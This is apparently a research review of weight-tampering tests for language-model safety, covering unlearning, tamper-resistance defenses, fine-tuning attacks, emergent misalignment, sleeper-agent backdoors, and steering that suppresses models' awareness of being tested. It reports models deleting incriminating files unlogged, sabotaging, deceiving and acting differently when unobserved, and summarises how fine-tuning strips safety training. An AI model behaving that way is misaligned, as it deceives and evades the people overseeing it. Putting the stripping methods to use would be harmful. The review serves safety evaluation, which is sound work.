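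An attack that succeeds on every model can't be used to rank them, and weight attacks can have this problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74 for all 21 models attacked, which leaves little room to rank them. A tester who wants a forecast therefore needs an attack weak enough to fail on some models, but its score won't work well as a bound, which requires the strongest attack available.

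Other studies show a gap between resistance to prompting and resistance to retraining, but do not measure whether one predicts the other. *BLADE* (2026) introduced an unlearning method for small Llama 3.2 models. The method resisted four kinds of attack from outside the model, but did worse when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget data. This is consistent with fine-tuning being the stronger test, although the forget data contains the forgotten answers, so fine-tuning could have taught them again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, reports robustness to changes in the model separately from robustness to changes in the input. Such results could be used to check both claims on other kinds of models.

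The relationship may not be the same for every base model, since even the unlearning can fail to carry over. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied RMU to four base models. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 69.8% to 32.9%, but Qwen3-32B's score rose from 81.5% to 83.0%. A variant of RMU worked on Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B. If training suppressed nothing, prompts and tampering have nothing to bring back, so the model can't be used to test whether internal tests predict prompt attacks. A replication on a new base model would first have to get each unlearning method to work there, then compare models that had forgotten similar amounts.

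## Models trained to resist tampering

Some developers train a model to withstand tampering, usually because they plan to release its weights. If the model passes a tampering test, the testers could not bring the unsafe behavior back with the attacks they tried in the time they spent. Other people might still recover it with different attacks or more time, just as a model that behaves safely on every test prompt might misbehave on others.

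Security ratings for safes are limited in the same way. As Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Simulating the attacker during training

Tampering weakened TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) the least of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared, but TAR also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) to resist an attacker who has the weights and can run, for example, 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume the attacker can't use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards.

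TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the activations for forget-set text towards random vectors. The second stage runs simulated attacks inside each training step. The software takes the current model, fine-tunes it for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how much the attack achieved. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the attack would achieve less. With θ for the weights, the training minimizes

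λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after the simulated fine-tuning, and E is the average over simulated attackers who use different data. L_TR is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is low when the model still predicts retain-set text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses. For biology, they were 4 and 1, and this stage ran for 750 steps.

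Computing an exact gradient would require tracking the effect of each starting weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by assuming that the attack adds a fixed amount to each weight. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the attacked model would be safer with that weight at 0.52. TAR lowers the original weight to 0.49, assuming the attack would then move it to 0.52. This reduces the computation enough to make training practical, but it is only an approximation because changing the starting weights can change how the attack moves them.

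Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when they chose L_TR to maximize the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens, than when they chose it to maximize the attacker's error. When they maximized the error, it rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. With the entropy loss, training eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps.

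They then tested the model with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the results for biology. The first column is accuracy before any attack on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the forgotten subject.

| Model | MMLU, unrelated subjects | WMDP-Bio before attacks | WMDP-Bio after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
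| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

This was much better than earlier methods, but the last column is an average, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 25 attacks reached 33.8% and the other reached 70%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied under LoRA-style fine-tuning and under some learning rates that the simulated attackers had not used, and they expected later work could patch these gaps. The version of TAR for refusal did less well. After tampering, attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

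### Rerunning the original attacks

Qi and colleagues first posted their study of TAR and representation noising (RepNoise) in December 2024, four months after TAR appeared. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also cite a claim that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They mostly used attacks that the developers had said their methods could withstand, so a failure would count against the original claims.

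For RepNoise, they did five runs with the developers' own model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples. The original result was within the range they observed. But at two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also reran three of the original attacks on TAR with five random seeds each, and again found that changing the seed alone could break the defense.

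Suppose an attack breaks a defense in one run out of five. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of reporting that the defense held. But an attacker can easily repeat the attack, and the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The results also changed when Qi and colleagues used different software to run the same fine-tuning, slightly altered the attack's settings, or made a small change to the prompt format in the final test. Their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, much longer than the runs in which Che and colleagues raised TAR only to 36%. That figure looks less reassuring given these results. Qi and colleagues grant that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to calling a defense durable after testing it against a narrow set of attacks.

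### Searching for the best attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search over attack settings for every model, and applied it to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Eight are base models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, eight are the post-trained versions of those models, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defense, such as TAR or latent adversarial training (LAT).

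Three of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples: one updated all the weights, one trained a LoRA adapter, and one used examples translated into French. Another three used jailbreak-tuning, which adds framing like that of a prompt attack to each harmful training example. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless book text, as a developer with no bad intentions might. The last was an embedding attack.

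For each fine-tuning attack on each model, an optimizer ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next. The researchers discarded any trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value. From the rest, they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. A form of jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against safety worked best on 14 of the 21 models. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

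The total of 21 slightly overstates the result because it includes base models, which have had little or no safety training for an attack to undo. Some of the others were not very safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering. The five defended models matter most, and none of them withstood the attacks.

Embedding attacks were comparatively mild on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But each one took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used one fixed group of settings instead of a 40-trial search. The comparison doesn't show that attacking activations is less effective than attacking weights. Still, a tester who relied on that single embedding attack could have passed models that fine-tuning broke easily.

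They also trained 21 defended models themselves, applying seven published defenses to each of three base models. With four of the defenses, the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two base models.

Another experiment shows that a defense can pass a weak attack and fail a strong one. The researchers tuned the settings of two defenses against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. One was Booster, which trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. With tuned settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses ended at 0.82 or higher.

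### Ability lost to the attack and to the defense

Without the limit on lost ability, the search can select models that are too damaged to be dangerous, because a model can earn a high StrongREJECT score with specific, convincing instructions that don't work. Fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B for the highest possible StrongREJECT score lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Guessing would give about 10%, since the questions have ten options.

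A low score after tampering can make a model look more resistant than it is. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and the largest averaged 0.84, but they refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). The smallest model scored lower mostly because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

The 10% limit applies to the attacker, but a defense can also damage the model before any attack begins. TAR's released model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of the drop came from formatting, since the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its replies, but the score rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the answers by their content.

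In return, TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. So TAR made refusal harder to remove, and an attacker might need to search longer. But the limit on lost ability was relative to TAR's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could stay within it with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.16, well below what would be acceptable from an attack on the original model.

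The defended model must therefore be compared with the original, and the attacked model with the defended one. Both comparisons need enough questions to keep sampling error small. Hossain and colleagues used 560, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about two points. For a model with that score, the 10% limit is only 4.5 points, so some attacks near the limit will qualify or fail by chance.

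### From activation attacks to weight attacks

LAT trains a model to behave well while an optimizer perturbs its activations. To see how far this might help against fine-tuning, split the network again into a lower part f and an upper part g. If fine-tuning changes only the lower part, from f to f′, the upper part receives

f′(x) = f(x) + δ, where δ = f′(x) − f(x)

This is the same as an activation attack. LAT prepares the model for it if δ is within the size limit used in training and the training found the worst perturbations of that size. But fine-tuning usually also changes g, and LAT does not train against a changed g. Moving the split to the last layer would put nearly all the weights below it, but a large enough perturbation there can produce almost any output, so no amount of training would make the model withstand it.

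The experiments suggest that little resistance carries over. After malicious tampering in TamperBench, the LAT model refused about as rarely as the undefended one, as did a model trained with ReFAT, which simulates removing the refusal direction during training. These and two other defended models refused roughly 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, RMU with LAT reached 64% under the best tampering attack, while RMU alone reached 57%.

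Some of the evidence is positive. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT modestly improved resistance to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues added LAT to circuit breaking, which is another name for representation rerouting, and found that it performed about equally well overall with and without LAT. The version with LAT tended to hold up better against some prompt attacks. It makes more sense for LAT to help against prompt attacks than against weight tampering, because a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

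Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect a model from other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested safeguards designed to stop people from fine-tuning open models for harmful use. Simple, well-known attacks that needed no harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three benchmarks. A model that can't learn harmful behavior from new examples may still retain plenty of it from pretraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. TAR's developers had explicitly excluded prompt attacks from their claims.

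### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the filtered models that also serve as controls for unlearning. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. They then kept any training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of them. The strict filter discarded the rest. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

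The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defenses they compared, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of the comparison because training it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, and because in earlier tests it was weak against fine-tuning and damaged fluency.

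Resistance to tampering is easier to explain after data filtering than after unlearning. If the filter worked, the weights contain little of the missing knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it to the model, and the 10,000 steps measure how slowly the model learns. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, well below Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 70%, so the result may not apply to a more capable model.

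The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, but none of the defenses, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering seems best suited to harms that depend on specialized facts, since it would be much harder to filter out everything that could teach a model to write, for example, a threatening letter.

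### Keeping knowledge in separate neurons

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to leave out before training begins. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead train a model on all the data but concentrate the knowledge from each source in known neurons. Each layer has a set of shared neurons, active for every document, and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source activates its own random selection from the pool. To unlearn a source, the developer stops activating its sink neurons.

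Training separates facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without needing labels. When a fact appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and that article's sinks receive updates that would store it, but updates from every other document interfere with the shared neurons. The sinks are active for far fewer documents, so they learn the fact first. The model's error on the fact is then low, which leaves little gradient to store it in the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles keep getting reinforced in the shared neurons.

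The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, which they treated as a single source. They then disabled the books' sinks, fine-tuned the model on some of the Harry Potter text and measured its error on the rest. The model relearned the books at nearly the same pace as a model that had never seen them, while an ordinary model made to unlearn the books with NPO recovered within 10 steps. Searching for prompts that would extract passages also worked about as well on the model with disabled sinks as on the one that had never seen the books.

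In a separate comparison on four standard benchmarks, a model with sinks averaged 0.560 and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 0.555, so the design caused no clear loss of general ability.

However, these tests disabled the Harry Potter sinks by activating those of the most similar other source instead, so the Harry Potter sinks were still in the weights. If a developer published such a model, anyone who knew which sinks belonged to the books could turn them back on without fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can also permanently set the weights of a source's sinks to zero. That would prevent this, but other sources use the same neurons.

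This side effect grows with the number of sources the developer deletes. In a second model, trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each article used 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks on average, so permanently deleting one would do little harm to any other. But each deletion removes a random 1.25% of the pool, so deleting 55 articles would destroy about half of it (0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5). Permanent deletion looks practical for a few large sources, such as a set of books, but much less practical for thousands of small requests.

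The method also requires the developer to define the sources before training, so it can't easily remove a subject scattered across many of them. It is still unknown whether the separation would survive later training, such as refusal training, or work in models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

### Outside attackers and attack budgets

Passing a tampering test is evidence of resistance only if the attackers did not build the defense, they searched thoroughly over settings and random seeds, their budget is stated, and the model is still useful. Independent attackers matter because developers improve a defense until it withstands the attacks they have. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks whenever they found ones that broke an early version of TAR. This is good practice, but it also means that the final version had already been selected for surviving those attacks.

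Papers that introduce a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, according to a 2025 review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best resist only several hundred steps. The favorable results for recent unlearning methods, such as those in *Unlearning That Lasts* and *BLADE*, also come from the papers that proposed them. TamperBench found no defense that withstood all its attacks while preserving general ability, but its experiments covered only models trained to refuse, so they don't test the claims for filtered data or separable neurons. Those claims also come from the researchers who built the models.

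An attack budget is most useful when testers measure the model throughout the attack. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open models, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into a single score. Two models can be equally unsafe at the end of a 1,000-step attack even though one became unsafe after 20 steps and the other after 900. The second model's defense takes 45 times as many steps to break, which a test that measures only at the beginning and end would miss.

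The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models cost about $200. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train each model. Even the longest attack in these studies therefore took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model, and a determined attacker could go much further.

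The cost of an attack is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps. The cost per step rises with model size, so the same 10,000 steps on a model with 70 billion parameters might cost about $2,000. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. If larger models relearn in fewer steps, that would offset some or all of the extra cost per step.

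## What a successful test shows about a model's tendencies

Most of the tests so far measure what a model knows or whether it complies with harmful requests. Developers also want to know whether a model might do unsafe things without being asked, such as deleting evidence or deceiving its operators. Suppose such behavior no longer appears in any ordinary test after safety training, but a tester brings it back by changing the model's activations or weights. The model may have kept the tendency through training, or the tester's change may have created a new one.

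### Revived or created

The argument that the model had the ability to hide its misconduct all along rests on how small the change was. To do so, a model has to work out which files are incriminating, notice when nobody is logging deletions and call the right tool. A single vector added to the activations can't contain instructions for all that, so the model must already have had the ability, and safety training must have left it in place.

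The same reasoning works well for facts but much less well for tendencies. A date such as 1975 has to come from either the weights or the attack. But a model trained on web text has processed stories about many liars and criminals and can write convincingly as any of them, so the change only has to select one. Choosing among 1,000 characters takes about 10 bits, and switching from a careful adviser to a reckless one takes one bit. So a change far too small to teach a skill can still make a model use that skill in a way it otherwise never would.

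The behavior's return is good evidence of a capability. Whether it is also evidence of a tendency depends on how often the same test would produce the behavior in a model without that tendency. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is disposed to sabotage its operators' work, and the test brings out sabotage in 90% of models with that disposition. If it also brings out sabotage in 80% of models without the disposition, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to only 11%. If it does so in 5% of models without the disposition, the probability rises to 67%.

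### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that a small change can create a tendency comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the broad misbehavior seems to depend on what the examples imply about their author's intentions.

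A very small weight change can produce this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that it occurs across model families and sizes, and even with a single rank-1 adapter, which trains only 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Training data that doesn't look malicious can also produce it. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, researchers trained a model on mistaken answers to math problems, and it became malicious and sycophantic and made up facts.

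Testers sometimes look for hidden tendencies by fine-tuning a model on examples of one kind of misconduct. If the model then misbehaves in other ways too, the training may have caused all of the misbehavior rather than revealed existing tendencies.

Nadaf's own experiments were designed to find what the model contained before any fine-tuning on bad advice. The original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same replies twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the replies were identical, the differences in activations over them reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions, called the "persona subspace".

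Adding the subspace to the original model's activations made the model misbehave, and larger doses made it misbehave more often. At successively larger doses, a judge model rated 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the coherent replies as misaligned. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The comparison model, which Nadaf had fine-tuned on bad advice, had a rate of 27.7%.

When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have stopped it from representing a bad character at all. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

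This result partly supports each side of the argument. The directions existed before the fine-tuning, so the training didn't have to create them. But a model that gave no misaligned answers without steering gave them 45.4% of the time when steered with a suitable vector. A tester who didn't know the model's history might have wrongly reported a hidden tendency, and the random-vector control would not have revealed the mistake.

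The evidence comes from one model and one independent researcher, and the origin of the subspace is unknown because it came from a model that had already been through instruction training. At this scale, Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between the two framings of the code. Insecure code led to misaligned replies 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence that the earlier model shapes the outcome. The activations that particular questions produced before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions would be. That fits the idea that narrow training draws on existing structure, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was disposed to misbehave.

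### Backdoors and trojans

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a behavior themselves. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, which behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that developers have found, often failed to remove this backdoor and could even strengthen it. Because Hubinger and colleagues had put the behavior there, later training or testing could not have created it.

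Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of several models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data without the triggers. They compared three ways of perturbing a model during fine-tuning: latent adversarial training (LAT), adversarial changes to the input or the embeddings, and random changes to the activations. If LAT removes a trojan that the other methods leave in place, its perturbations probably affect something in the model that the trigger also affects.

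The advantage of latent adversarial training (LAT) over adversarial training on inputs varied widely. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier with eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch pasted onto the picture and four by features that occur naturally in some pictures. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy on clean images against resistance to the trojans. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on inputs did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. In a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was 1.0%.

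Researchers planted trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat by adding a keyword and a nonsense reply to 25 training examples per trojan. Latent adversarial training (LAT) removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks when the clean data came from one set of conversations, but worse when it came from another. In some runs, all three methods left a trojan more firmly established than before. A perturbation can thus miss a planted behavior completely, and training against that perturbation can strengthen the behavior.

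Sheshadri and colleagues got clearer results by giving the attacker a target. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. When the prompt contained the right keyword, these models gave helpful answers to harmful requests. They assumed the developer had only a vague idea of the bad behavior and didn't know the keyword. They trained each model to prefer harmless replies using direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without LAT. In the LAT version, an optimizer pushed the activations towards the harmful reply.

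A reward model, trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, then scored the replies to prompts that did contain the keyword. Higher scores mean safer replies. The table gives the results for four of the backdoors.

| Backdoor | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. In a variant where the training prompts included another team's guesses at the keyword, that model scored −12.7 after DPO and 2.4 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT to DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

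The optimizer apparently reached much of what the keyword activated without ever being given the keyword. But LAT didn't fully remove the backdoor. The four LAT models in the table scored about 4 without the keyword, so the keyword still made their replies worse. The experiment also tests a way of removing backdoors. Detecting them would require knowing whether a perturbation brings out harmful replies more easily in a backdoored model than in a clean one, which Sheshadri and colleagues don't report.

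*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* comes closer to a test that reveals a planted behavior. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that it used Python type hints (notes in code about a variable's data type) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector that suppressed the model's recognition of evaluation made it act as if deployed. A vector for "this is an evaluation" presumably doesn't encode anything about type hints, so it is hard to argue that the vector created the change in coding style. However, the method depended on knowing what kind of cue triggered the behavior. In an ordinary model, the link between cue and behavior may also be less clear than one taught by documents that state it explicitly.

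### Dampening recognition of evaluation

Developers have reason to run perturbation tests on models nobody has tampered with. A model that behaves well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that weaken the internal representations behind this recognition and measure whether misbehavior rises.

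The main evaluation put the model in 100 artificial scenarios, or honeypots, that each gave it a chance to misbehave. In one, the model had shared a company's proprietary techniques, a scan was about to reveal this, and a maintenance window allowed it to delete the files without leaving a log entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any scenario, but over 80% of its replies mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

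Anthropic's researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent such recognition. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, or features, most of which respond to a recognizable topic. One of these ten responded to fake or suspicious content. The other four vectors were differences between the activations for paired sentences, such as one describing an AI undergoing testing and one describing an AI talking to a user. The researchers steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error to make the effect as large as possible without making the text incoherent.

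| Evaluation | Replies mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Every vector reduced mentions of testing in the honeypots, but most either didn't raise the rate of misaligned actions or raised it only to between 1% and 5%. Ten random features of the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Even with the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less often than an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage).

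In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers dampened the vector representing testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that the unsteered model had recognized the test without saying so, and that this affected its reply. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which was unusual for misconduct in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. Under either explanation, steering would have caused some of the misbehavior that the test measured.

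Anthropic also considers that a vector might combine recognition of tests with a representation of ethical behavior. This is less likely because the paired sentences don't refer to good or bad conduct. The result could also occur without the model deliberately deceiving its testers, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles.

Comparing the final model with an earlier snapshot helps separate test recognition from real improvement. Dampening that recognition raised the earlier snapshot's misbehavior more than the final model's, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. If training had only taught the model to recognize tests, the two snapshots should have behaved equally badly once that recognition was gone, so Anthropic concludes that the final model had also improved in other ways. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nearly every vector reduced the earlier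 snapshot's mentions of testing to zero, while the final model seems to have kept more of its recognition. That may have kept its misbehavior down.

In longer conversations with an auditing model, steering with several of the vectors increased misconduct, and the largest increases were well outside the range that random features produced. The steered model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios but did not start pursuing bad goals of its own, so even this result is stronger evidence about compliance than about what the model would do unprompted.

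The system card also describes logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models. A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The amplified score is

target + α(target − previous)

If the older model gives a token a score of 2 and the newer one gives it 3, amplification with α set to 1 raises the score to 4. Amplification made the model mention testing more frequently, and often earlier. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. Anthropic thinks such training might cause rudeness if taken too far. That prediction is about a different model, so it isn't evidence that this one was secretly rude.

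### Later models

Random directions had a larger effect in the next published test, on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that dampening recognition modestly increased misaligned behavior in automated audits, but random features did the same to a lesser degree, so some of the increase was probably due to steering in general. Misbehavior in a blackmail scenario rose slightly under some of the chosen vectors and not under random ones. Results on research sabotage and another agentic evaluation didn't change.

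On tests of sycophancy and resistance to deceiving users, several vectors made Opus 4.5 behave worse and others made it behave better. Random vectors sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Anthropic also dampened the model's recognition that it was being evaluated and its representations of refusal, to check for sandbagging on practical biology questions. Neither intervention significantly changed the scores.

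The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Anthropic says this could mean that the model is more willing to help with misuse in real use than the evaluations suggest. Alternatively, the model might spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active during real attempts at misuse.

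hugobowne's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, gives a similar account of Claude Mythos Preview. Dampening increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and misbehavior stayed below the levels of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 may be an exception. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppressing recognition of evaluation increased deceptive behavior more than in earlier models, and Anthropic said that this needed further work and was not fully resolved before release. This result matters more because deception is closer to the model's own tendencies than cooperation with misuse is, but it is hard to weigh without knowing the size of the effect and the result of the random control.

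In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behavior.

A tester can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model behave better, and so has to steer both towards and away from recognition. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering Qwen3 away from recognizing a test doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks. But the paper also reports that steering open models towards recognition made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical, and made some of them do so when the tasks involved real data too.

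### Random changes of equal size

The strength of random perturbations as a control depends on how the tester draws them. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction. Nadaf's model has 5,120 dimensions, so a random vector typically moves the activations along any given meaningful direction by only about 1.4% of the vector's length, and so it is expected to do little. Random features from a sparse autoencoder, as in Anthropic's tests, are a stronger control because they are directions the model uses.

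The Sonnet 4.5 test compared 14 chosen vectors with ten random ones, so even if the chosen vectors were no better than random, the most effective of the 24 would be a chosen one about 58% of the time. The maximum misbehavior rate of 8–9% is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that several chosen vectors raised misbehavior above zero and no random ones did. Anthropic also only partly matched the vectors' sizes. It gave the ten chosen features and the random vectors the same length but scaled the four vectors from paired sentences separately.

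### A model that never had the behavior

Testing random directions doesn't establish whether a well-chosen direction would produce the same behavior in any model, as Nadaf's original model shows. To find out, the tester has to run the same perturbation on a control model, as with unlearning, but in this case the control is a model without the tendency.

Researchers who plant a behavior can train an otherwise identical model without the poisoned examples for comparison, but no such model exists for an ordinary model. The nearest substitute is usually the base model or an earlier snapshot, whose own tendencies are also uncertain. An older model can't fill this role because it may have the same tendency or a worse one.

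For fine-tuning tests, the control can be a copy of the model that receives the same amount of harmless training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one and measures how much eight kinds of misbehavior change from the base model's level, since a score for the fine-tuned model alone would include whatever the base model already did. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, training on bad data from four subjects produced misaligned replies 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the same amount of benign data from four subjects, so fine-tuning alone was clearly not the cause. To tell whether the bad data revealed a tendency or taught one, the tester also needs to fine-tune a model without the tendency on the same bad data.

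### The smallest change that works

A large enough perturbation can make almost any model misbehave, so the tester should start at zero, increase the perturbation gradually and record the size at which the unsafe behavior begins. If the behavior begins at a much smaller size in the tested model than in the control, the tested model was closer to showing it.

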